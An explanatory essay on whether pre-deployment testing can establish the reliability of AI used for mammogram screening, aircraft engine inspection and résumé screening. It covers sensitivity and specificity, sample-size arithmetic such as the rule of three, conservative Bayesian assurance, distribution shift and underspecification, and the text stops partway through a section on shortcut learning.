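# Can Testing Alone Assure the Reliability of AI in Cancer Imaging, Aircraft Maintenance and Hiring?

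## The three uses of AI and what reliability means in each

Hospitals, aircraft maintenance companies and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify mammograms that may show cancer, engine parts that may have cracks and applicants who may suit a job. Most modern systems of this kind are built with machine learning, in which developers feed an algorithm many past examples and the algorithm adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the known answers. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so engineers can't check it line by line as they would a formula. The usual substitute is to run the system on cases and count its mistakes.

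In pre-deployment testing, developers or buyers check a system's output on chosen cases before it affects any real decision. Patients, passengers and applicants need assurance, meaning justified confidence that failures will stay below a stated rate in actual use. How much assurance a test can give depends on what the system does, who acts on its output and how anyone would find out that it was wrong, all of which differ a good deal between medicine, aviation and hiring.

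### Reading mammograms

Most of the strong evidence on AI in cancer imaging concerns mammography, the X-ray screening of women without symptoms. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes the British programme, which invites women between 50 and 70 for screening every three years. Two trained readers look at each mammogram, and each decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration for a final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want to call the woman back.

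An AI system takes the images from one examination, usually four, and returns a score for how suspicious they look, often with boxes drawn around the suspicious areas. A screening programme can let the AI replace one of the two readers and send disagreements between human and machine to arbitration. It can also show the score and boxes to radiologists as they read, or use the score for triage, to decide how many radiologists read the examination. The Swedish MASAI trial combined triage with on-screen support. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The trial's final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Other programmes have tried AI as an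 extra reader on top of two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a version in which a high enough score sends the scan to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist flagged it. People still make the final call-back decision in all of these arrangements.

A false alarm brings a healthy woman back for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, lists anxiety and unnecessary and invasive procedures among the harms. The mistake is discovered fairly soon, when the further tests find no cancer. A miss takes much longer to discover. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a miss may delay the diagnosis until symptoms appear or until the next screening round, when the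 disease may be more advanced. A cancer diagnosed between two rounds, after a screen was read as normal, is called an interval cancer. Counting misses therefore means waiting two or three years.

### Inspecting aircraft and predicting failures

Engine inspectors look inside a jet engine with a borescope, a thin camera fed through small ports. They care most about the high-pressure turbine, where blades and disks spin fast in very hot gas. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for Aerospace* (2026) describes a Rolls-Royce system that captures a standard set of images of every blade, records where each blade sits and marks damage. The software relates each blade's condition to how the airline has used the engine, and predicts how much longer the engine can stay on the wing. It is unclear how much of this already runs without a person, because the Institute describes a full production deployment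 but also lists damage recognition and recommended actions among the system's "emerging" capabilities.

GE's borescope tool does a narrower job, guiding technicians to the images they should review. GE Aerospace says this cuts inspection time in half. GE has also built a more automated system for inspecting single engine parts. According to Aviation Week, the software selects the right image, checks it for cracks or missing coating, and compares any damage with GE's limits for keeping the part in service. A trained person needs between 8.5 and 12 hours to inspect one such part. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026), a GE publication, dates the first AI-guided robots for turbine inspection to the fall of 2024. FL Technics, a maintenance company, uses AI to look for surface damage on the outside of aircraft (*Entrusting Flight Safety to AI*, 2026).

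In predictive maintenance, software uses sensor readings and service records, rather than a new inspection of the part, to estimate when a component will fail. A planner then schedules the component's removal before that time.

An inspector or engineer normally acts on all of this output. If the system and the inspector both miss a crack, it can grow until the part breaks, in the worst case in flight. A false alarm leads to a second inspection or the removal of a sound engine from the wing. Removing an engine is expensive because many operators now wait 180 to 200 days or more for a narrowbody engine to come back from the shop, according to Oliver Wyman's *The new MRO supply paradigm*, a 2026 survey of the maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) business.

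When AI misses a crack in an aircraft engine part, the next inspection may reveal it, or mechanics may find it when they take the engine apart. But if they replace the part on schedule and scrap it unexamined, nobody learns of the miss. When AI predicts that a part will fail and the planner removes it, the failure can no longer happen, so only a close examination of the part can show whether the warning was right.

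### Screening job applicants

A hiring system typically pulls skills, past jobs and qualifications from each résumé, compares them with the job posting and gives the applicant a score. It then either shows the recruiter a ranked list or applies a rule and drops everyone who fails it. SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, lists parsing résumés and matching candidates to jobs among current uses of AI.

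In hiring, a person usually makes the formal decision. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey of hiring managers by the company Resume Genius. In it, 19% said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people have set, and only 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. But a ranking can reject people without anyone intending it. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, the other 370 people are rejected without a human looking at their applications.

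A hiring system is meant to identify suitable applicants, so a miss is a good candidate whom it rejects or ranks too low. The candidate loses a chance at a job, and the employer loses a good worker. A false alarm is an unsuitable applicant who moves forward, which leads to a wasted interview or a bad hire, and the employer will probably find out. Employers almost never discover misses, because nobody observes the work of a person who was never hired. Many employers also make little effort to check. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said that they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

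### How far each use has spread

Staff shortages encourage the use of AI in cancer imaging and aircraft maintenance. Warren and colleagues put the British shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, and two-thirds of Oliver Wyman's respondents find hiring aircraft technicians moderately to very challenging.

Using public information about mammography facilities in Texas, Gao, Windett and colleagues (2026) found that 214 of 625 (34.2%) had adopted AI, as reported in *Geographic Clustering and Facility Technological Capacity Associated with Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In a survey of 215 American breast radiologists, about 47% had put cancer-detection AI into use, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* (August 2026). The difference is unsurprising, since the first figure covers facilities in a single state and the second covers specialists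 who chose to answer. Several regions in Sweden have introduced AI-supported screening, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*.

Published estimates of AI use in hiring range from about a quarter to four-fifths. SHRM found in December 2025 that 39% of its respondents had AI in HR and 27% had it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had it in HR. (SHRM gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Resume Genius's figure is nearly 80%, but it covers hiring managers who use AI anywhere in the process, including to organize interviews. The 27% figure is a better guide to how many organizations have adopted AI for recruiting, though it includes writing job ads as well as screening people.

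Aircraft maintenance is further behind. In both 2025 and 2026, 58% of Oliver Wyman's respondents placed their companies at the "experimental" stage. The firm's earlier survey, *The MRO Demand Challenge*, found that two-thirds expected widespread adoption within five years, while FL Technics cites expert estimates of at least a decade for full-scale use. The engine makers are moving faster than these figures suggest. GE is sending its blade tool to more than a dozen shops, both its own and its customers', and Pratt & Whitney bought a Dutch maker of borescope software in 2026, according to AIN's *Pratt & Whitney Adds AI to Borescope Inspections after Latest Purchase* (2026). None of these figures measures the share of inspections that use AI.

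### Counting the errors

Two numbers describe how often a yes-or-no system errs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases, such as cancers or cracks, that the system flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag. In the MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for screening with AI support. Those figures are for radiologists working with the software, and the software alone would have scored differently.

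Take 10,000 women, of whom 70 have breast cancer, and round the sensitivity to 80%:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 56 found | about 149 false alarms | about 205 |
| Not called back | 14 missed | about 9,781 correctly cleared | about 9,795 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

The system calls back 56 of the 70 women with cancer (80%) and 149 of the 9,930 healthy women (1.5%). False alarms outnumber the cancers found by more than two to one because there are so many more healthy women. About one in four of the women called back has cancer, compared with about one in 700 of those sent home.

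The system's accuracy, the share of all women it classified correctly, is 98.4%. A system that never flagged anyone would score 99.3% but miss every cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold somebody chooses for how high a score must be before the system flags an examination. Hovda and colleagues ran a commercial system on about a million Norwegian examinations and compared its scores with the cancers that doctors had found at screening or in the interval afterwards. Flagging the 10% of examinations with the highest scores caught 80.1% of the cancers. Flagging 3% caught 67.0%, flagging 2% caught 61.8% and flagging 1% caught 50.6%.

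Per 10,000 examinations, about 77 of which involved cancer, flagging 1% of them instead of 10% cuts false flags from about 939 to about 61 but raises missed cancers from about 15 to about 38. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once; that takes a better system or a better arrangement of people around it. Where to set the threshold depends on how to weigh missed cancers against false flags. This is a judgement about women's lives and hospital budgets, and the software's developers have no special authority over it.

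Every error rate also depends on the choice of reference standard, the source taken as the correct answer, such as a biopsy or years of follow-up. In the British study, Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months. The readers and the AI together caught 92.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found. When the count also included interval cancers and cancers from the next round, sensitivity fell to 49.2%, although the call-back decisions were the same. Two human readers without AI reached 48.0% on the longer count, so the low figure does not by itself show that the software performed poorly. The problem is worse in hiring, where a tester who uses recruiters' past choices as the correct answer measures agreement with recruiters, who may have been wrong.

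### What "reliable" has to mean

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors have an established way to define safety. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when that risk is below the level society accepts in a given context. This method works only if the designers specify where and how people will use the system, and people then use it that way.

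On this view, reliability is a bounded failure rate under stated conditions of use. A proper claim would be, for example, that for women aged 50 to 69, with a specified make of scanner, a specified threshold and two radiologists reading the high scores, the programme will miss no more than 25% of cancers over two years and call back no more than 2% of healthy women. This claim is useful because every part of it can turn out false. The figure "98% accurate" doesn't state the conditions of use or limit either kind of error. It combines misses with false alarms, and it changes with how common the disease is. It also describes a past sample and sets no limit on future errors.

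The Aerospace Technology Institute warns that AI models may do well overall and still behave unpredictably in particular cases, and that "mostly right" is not enough in many production settings. Aircraft engineers therefore prefer probability of detection, the chance of finding a flaw as a function of its size, to a single figure for all cracks. In hiring, auditors often report an impact ratio, which compares selection rates between groups but does not measure whether the people selected were good candidates. Conditions can also change after the test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran on live cases at 12 British sites, the cases differed enough from the earlier ones (a distribution shift) that the threshold needed resetting.

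The size of the bound matters as much as its form. The National Academies committee contrasts a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards require for some critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because benchmark errors are counted per image, while engineers usually state such failure rates per hour of operation. A borescope tool also doesn't have to meet the standard for flight controls, since an inspector and later inspections can catch its errors. Still, the committee considers a gap that wide "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

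Both the maker and the buyer of a system can test it. An audit is an examination of the system or its records by someone independent of both, and can happen before deployment or long after. Independence removes one reason to doubt the result, but an auditor who uses the same cases and reference standard as the maker or buyer will get the same numbers.

Any test yields a count of errors on a set of cases, at one threshold and against one reference standard. Claims about the future go beyond that count, some much further than others. One claim is that the error rate will stay below some figure on further cases from the same source. Bolder claims are that it will stay below that figure at a hospital with other scanners or after the next software update, or that the inspector will catch whatever the software misses. Which claims about future errors can a test support, and which need other evidence?

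## How much a finite test can prove

Even if a system passes every test, its true failure rate may be above zero. How high that rate could plausibly be depends on how many cases the tester ran.

### When nothing goes wrong

Let p be the true probability that a system fails on a case. Assume that the cases are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The system then gets through n cases without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run of n cases would take remarkable luck, and the tester can reasonably reject that value of p. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

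p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n once n passes about 30. After 100 cases without a failure, the exact limit is 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of nearly 6%.

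| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. They found, as Strigini (2021) recounts, that showing a fatality rate of about one per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles of test driving. That is 100 cars driving nonstop for 12.5 years.

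Crack detection needs far less testing. If an inspection system finds 29 out of 29 cracks of a given size, the tester can claim at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, because a system that finds only 90% of cracks would find all 29 just 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). Finding 59 out of 59 supports a claim of 95% detection at the same confidence. A tester who wants to allow for one miss has to plan a larger test from the start, and the system must find at least 45 out of 46 cracks to support the 90% claim. Even a system that finds 98% of cracks has a 44% chance of missing at least one of 29 and failing the smallest test.

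Breast screening systems regularly miss cancers, so testers estimate sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, instead of expecting a test with no misses. With n cancers and a sensitivity of s, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). Estimating a sensitivity near 80% to within 5 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 cancers. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 31,000 screens, which is a large but feasible study. The Norwegian study of about a million examinations included some 7,700 cancers, enough to bring the margin below one percentage point.

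Sensitivity is much harder to measure in small subgroups. Suppose a tenth of the 246 cancers occur in women of one ethnic group, or in women screened on one make of scanner. With about 25 cancers, the margin of error grows to 16 points, so an observed sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true value anywhere from 64% to 96%. Reducing the margin to 5 points for that group would take about 310,000 screens, unless the researchers deliberately recruit more of its members. If a group has only ten cancers and the system finds all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A test can therefore measure overall sensitivity well without revealing a serious weakness in a small group of women.

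All of these figures assume independent cases. Thirty cracks on three blades from the same engine, photographed under the same light, provide less information than thirty cracks from thirty engines. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that there is often good reason to expect correlated software failures, and that even small departures from independence can change a reliability estimate significantly.

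### One in a billion

The most quoted reliability requirement in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. This is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a critical system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

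In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible test could show such a rate. They first treated the software as a black box, meaning that the tester feeds it inputs and checks the outputs without looking inside. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

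Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. One was to replace a long test with a prediction based on how reliability improves as engineers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. They explained that bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures.

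The other idea is redundancy. Three teams write three versions of a program, and the computer takes a vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely not reveal a single joint failure. Knight and Leveson had already tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

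When a person checks an AI system's work, how many errors they catch depends on whether both make the same mistakes. If the software and the inspector each miss 10% of cracks, together they miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. A faint crack in a bad photograph is hard for both to see, so they may miss the same ones.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Software that reads mammograms or résumés is close to this case. At a tenth of a second each, 100 computers could process three billion mammograms in about five weeks. But nobody has three billion mammograms with known outcomes to test it on.

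Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the observer should believe that the program will run for another t hours without failing with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50% and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 50% chance of another billion, the program must first run for a billion hours without failing.

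Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, restate this argument for AI in the version of June 2025. To assure a rate of one failure in 10^9 hours, a tester would need about 10^9 failure-free hours, or some 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies it would still take over a century. (The table above gives three times as many cases because it asks for 95% confidence. A system with a rate of exactly one in 10^9 hours would survive a test of 10^9 hours 37% of the time.)

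Bloomfield and Rushby add that the arithmetic holds only under several conditions, which they consider very demanding even for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The tester has to draw the cases at random from real use, and the person or program that judges each result has to judge correctly. The future also has to resemble the past, which may no longer be true once a hospital buys new scanners.

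The three sectors meet these conditions unevenly. A screening programme can test an AI on the scans of every woman it examined in a given year, which is better than using a random sample, and compare the results with biopsies and follow-up. A collection of cracked turbine blades is rarely a random sample, because shops keep the blades whose cracks somebody noticed. Hiring has plenty of real cases but no reliable way to judge who should have got the job.

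### Starting from more than ignorance

An engineer who has studied a design for months already has some idea of how reliable it is, and Bayesian statistics can take this into account. Before the test, the assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them using the test results. But a test with no failures provides so little information that the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may be optimistic without justification.

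Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed, the assessor states only what the evidence can support, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the least favourable one. Call the prior confidence θ, the rate it refers to ε and the rate that the system has to meet p, where p is larger than ε. After n failure-free cases, the worst-case confidence that the system meets its requirement is

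θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

If p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, an assessor who starts out 80% confident in the claim needs about 1,730 cases without a failure to reach 95%, and one who starts at 90% needs about 830. The standard test, which uses no prior, needs 2,995. But an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 3,270, so a weak prior doesn't reduce testing. The comparison is slightly inexact because the assessor's 95% is the probability that the claim is true, while the standard test only ensures that a bad system would pass at most 5% of the time.

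Bloomfield and Rushby give a more dramatic example, in which assessors are 95% confident that a system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failure, it will probably run for another 10n without failure. Without the assessors' prior confidence, the chance would be 1 in 11. Applying Salako and Muhammad's worst-case formula to the example gives about 96%. However, the assessors would have said 95% or more before any test, because a system with no faults never fails. The test added about one percentage point, and the rest came from examining the design.

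The tenfold multiplier also lets engineers gather evidence in stages, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft system may need assurance for 10^9 hours over its whole life, but in its first year a handful of aircraft might fly only 10^5 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that 10^4 test hours are then enough to begin, and ten copies of the system can complete those in six weeks. A first year without failures justifies more flying hours in the second, and so on. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this as a way to manage the roll-out of a new type of system while keeping the risk acceptable.

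Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, rejects bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when there is justified prior confidence, but objects that the early users carry more risk. Suppose that the operator tolerates a 1% chance of failure in each year, and that flying grows from 10^5 hours in the first year to 10^6 in a later one. The tolerated failure rate per hour is then ten times higher in the first year. Bloomfield and Rushby concede the point but consider the practice ethical, because the risk is tolerable at every stage. That is a fair answer if the prior is right, but if it is wrong, early passengers may face more than the tolerated risk before anyone discovers the error.

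Priors are sometimes badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, both of which had passed thorough and costly safety assessments. Even a small doubt can dominate the average failure rate. If an assessor is 99% sure that the failure rate is one in ten million, but admits a 1% chance that it is one in a thousand, the average is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the rate the assessor thinks most likely.

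Software updates and new surroundings also weaken the evidence from earlier use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving vehicles in which the failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence that the vehicle meets this limit is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90%, where it levels off.

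### Whether anyone can examine a learned system

For conventional software, engineers get the prior by showing that the design meets its requirements in all circumstances, which they can do because they understand how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for most systems built with machine learning, which would leave engineers without this basis for a strong prior. Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognizable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is still some way from the understanding that assurance needs. The National Academies committee adds that mathematical proofs about neural networks cover only narrow kinds of change to the input and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

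One response is to base the prior on something other than the learned part. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing the learned part with a simpler safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and then take over the controls, however the AI behaves.

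This works much less well for reading images. Conventional software can check that a mammogram belongs to the right woman, or that the camera has photographed every blade, but it can't check whether the AI has overlooked a tumour. Software that could do that would make the AI largely unnecessary. A radiologist, an inspector or a later examination has to provide the check, and somebody must also measure the error rate of each.

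A good record with similar products can also provide some evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is useful support for a modest claim but almost none for a claim of one in a billion.

### Putting the evidence together

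Engineers of critical systems set out their reasons in an assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes this as a tree with a main claim at the top, smaller claims that support it, evidence at the bottom, and an argument for each step. The people who write the case must also search for "defeaters", which are reasons a step might fail.

Their worked example concerns the judge of the test results. Suppose that it performed well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, an unsound judge might have performed just as well. Evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has no weight, so the case would need better evidence that the judge is sound.

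For breast screening, the main claim might be that a programme will miss no more than 25% of cancers. A test on 31,000 women supports part of that claim. The hospital also has to show that those women resemble the ones it invites for screening, that the follow-up was long enough to find the missed cancers, and that it runs the tested version of the software at the tested threshold.

Testing a system against its requirements will not reveal whether the requirements themselves are wrong. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) traces modern aircraft accidents involving software to faults in the safety requirements, and attributes none to failures in checking the software against them. The designers of the 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

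### The failure rate each sector needs

Error rates in breast screening are easy to measure by these standards. A few hundred cancers give a usable estimate of sensitivity, and about 2,300 healthy women are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point. Hiring systems also make errors at rates of several per cent or more. A few hundred applicants with known job performance would be enough for a rough estimate, but employers lack that information for the people they reject. In both sectors the required sample sizes are manageable, and the main doubt is whether the test uses the right cases and the right standard for judging the answers.

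In aircraft maintenance, testers can use a few dozen cracked parts to measure how often a system finds cracks of a given size. They can't directly measure a one-in-a-billion rate of catastrophic engine failure, so they have to estimate it by combining rates that they can measure. Suppose, for illustration, that one blade in 10,000 has a dangerous crack and the software misses 10% of them. Then one blade in 100,000 returns to service with a missed crack. An inspector who independently catches 90% of those reduces the figure to one in a million. Testers can measure each of these rates separately, but multiplying them assumes that the software and the inspector miss cracks independently, and no feasible test can confirm that at the level aviation needs. The rest of the evidence has to come from the engine's design, repeated inspections and the approval process.

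One way to close the gap is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant's designers must use separate safety mechanisms to reach the overall target. By the rule of three, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and testing that many is feasible.

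## Why a good test result may not carry over to new cases

The sample sizes above are based on the assumption that later cases will resemble those in the test. Under a distribution shift, later cases differ from the test cases, and a larger test does not solve this problem if the added cases come from the same source as the original ones.

### Changed inputs, changed frequency and a changed link

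Let x stand for what the system receives, such as a mammogram, and y for what it should detect, such as cancer. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y) is the frequency of the condition. P(y|x) is the probability of the condition given a particular input, and P(x|y) is the probability of a particular input given the condition. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses these quantities to define several shifts, including:

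- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, so the condition becomes rarer or more common but looks as it did before.
- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different meaning.

The examples in this table are invented. The measured ones further down come mostly from medical imaging.

| | Cancer imaging | Aircraft maintenance | Hiring |
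|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | More of the women screened have dense breasts | A shop buys a borescope with a brighter lamp | Résumés arrive from a country with a different format |
| Changed frequency | Cancer becomes rarer among the women screened | The fleet ages and cracks become more common | A competitor closes and more applicants are qualified |
| Changed link | Pathologists adopt a stricter definition of early cancer | A new alloy makes a crack of the same appearance more dangerous | The job changes and the same résumé no longer predicts success |

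Covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases, can raise the error rate even if the system handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose it misreads 2% of ordinary mammograms and 20% of those with dense tissue. If women with dense breasts go from 10% to 50% of those screened, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%. A tester who has measured both rates can predict this rise by reweighting the old results. Reweighting is unreliable for kinds of images that were rare in the old test, because there were too few of them to measure their error rate well.

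Concept shift is harder to deal with because the rule the system learned is now wrong. In medicine, the link between image and diagnosis is partly a human convention. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, cite figures from 36 Dutch laboratories on ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer. The share of cases that each laboratory graded as high-grade ranged from 30% to 73%. A system that reproduced one laboratory's grades perfectly could look quite wrong at another. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) notes that correcting for such a difference may require experts to relabel some of the data.

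Real changes often mix these types. A new scanner changes the images, which people usually treat as covariate shift. If the new images hide small tumours, an image with no visible tumour also becomes weaker evidence that the patient has none.

### When cancer becomes half as common

The earlier example had 10,000 women, 70 cancers, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. Suppose the number of cancers falls to 35, but they look the same as before.

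| Women with cancer | Cancers found | False alarms | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 56 | about 149 | 27% |
| 35 | 28 | about 149 | 16% |

The model hasn't changed, and neither has its sensitivity or specificity. But it now has half as many cancers to find and almost the same number of healthy women to flag by mistake. Radiologists have to investigate more than five false alarms for each cancer found, where previously there were fewer than three. With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and π for the frequency of cancer, the share of flags that are true is

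sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

P(y|x) has therefore changed too, but anyone who knows the new frequency of cancer can calculate the change. Halving the frequency roughly halves the odds that a flagged woman has cancer, which lowers the probability from 27% to 16%. A hospital can use the same calculation to correct a system's reported probabilities without retraining the system.

Correcting a model for a change in disease frequency is safe only if nothing else has changed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that this correction may make a model's output much worse when the images themselves have changed. The mistake is easy to make because a new scanner and a change in disease frequency can alter the model's scores in similar ways.

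### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error rate in a new setting. It is the error rate in the old setting, plus a measure of how much the inputs differ, plus the combined error of the best single model for both settings:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the model, S is the old (source) setting and T is the new (target) setting. Any two models that the developers could have chosen disagree on some share of cases in S and some share in T. The term d is twice the largest difference between those two shares for any such pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates in S and T for any single one of these models.

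An ordinary test estimates ε_S(h). Researchers can estimate d from unlabelled cases, such as mammograms without diagnoses, if they allow for sampling error. But λ includes errors in the new setting, so they can't measure it without labelled data from that setting. Ben-David and colleagues' method works when λ is small, but concept shift can make λ large. If a new definition of cancer reverses the correct answer for 10% of images, every model must be wrong about each of those images in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 0.1.

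For modern networks, the middle term, ½ d, can also make the guarantee useless. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to identify which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray. The networks were right more than 99.9% of the time for two of the systems. When networks can separate two settings that well, ½ d is about 0.999, so the formula allows an error rate of 100%. The actual error may be far lower, but confirming that requires labelled cases from the new hospital.

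### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training usually starts from random numbers, so repeating it with the same data produces a somewhat different model each time. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. These models may still behave differently on new kinds of cases, and developers cannot tell from the test which one to prefer.

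Ten models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting values used in the last stage of training. The models performed similarly on the standard test. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller number of photographs in this second test did not easily explain the difference.

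A second experiment is closer to hiring. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of the language model BERT that judged how similar two sentences were. The versions' judgements all agreed well with people's, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but the versions differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little to do with test performance. A résumé screener built on such a model could inherit a strong or weak stereotype, and an employer who looked only at the test score wouldn't know which.

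This also weakens the case for trusting a retrained system because its predecessor did well. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, such as changing a detail that should not matter and checking whether the output changes. These tests help, but somebody has to think of the right detail to change.

### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies the condition in the training data but is not a sign of it. In 2018, Zech and colleagues documented a case in networks trained to detect pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore do well by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from.

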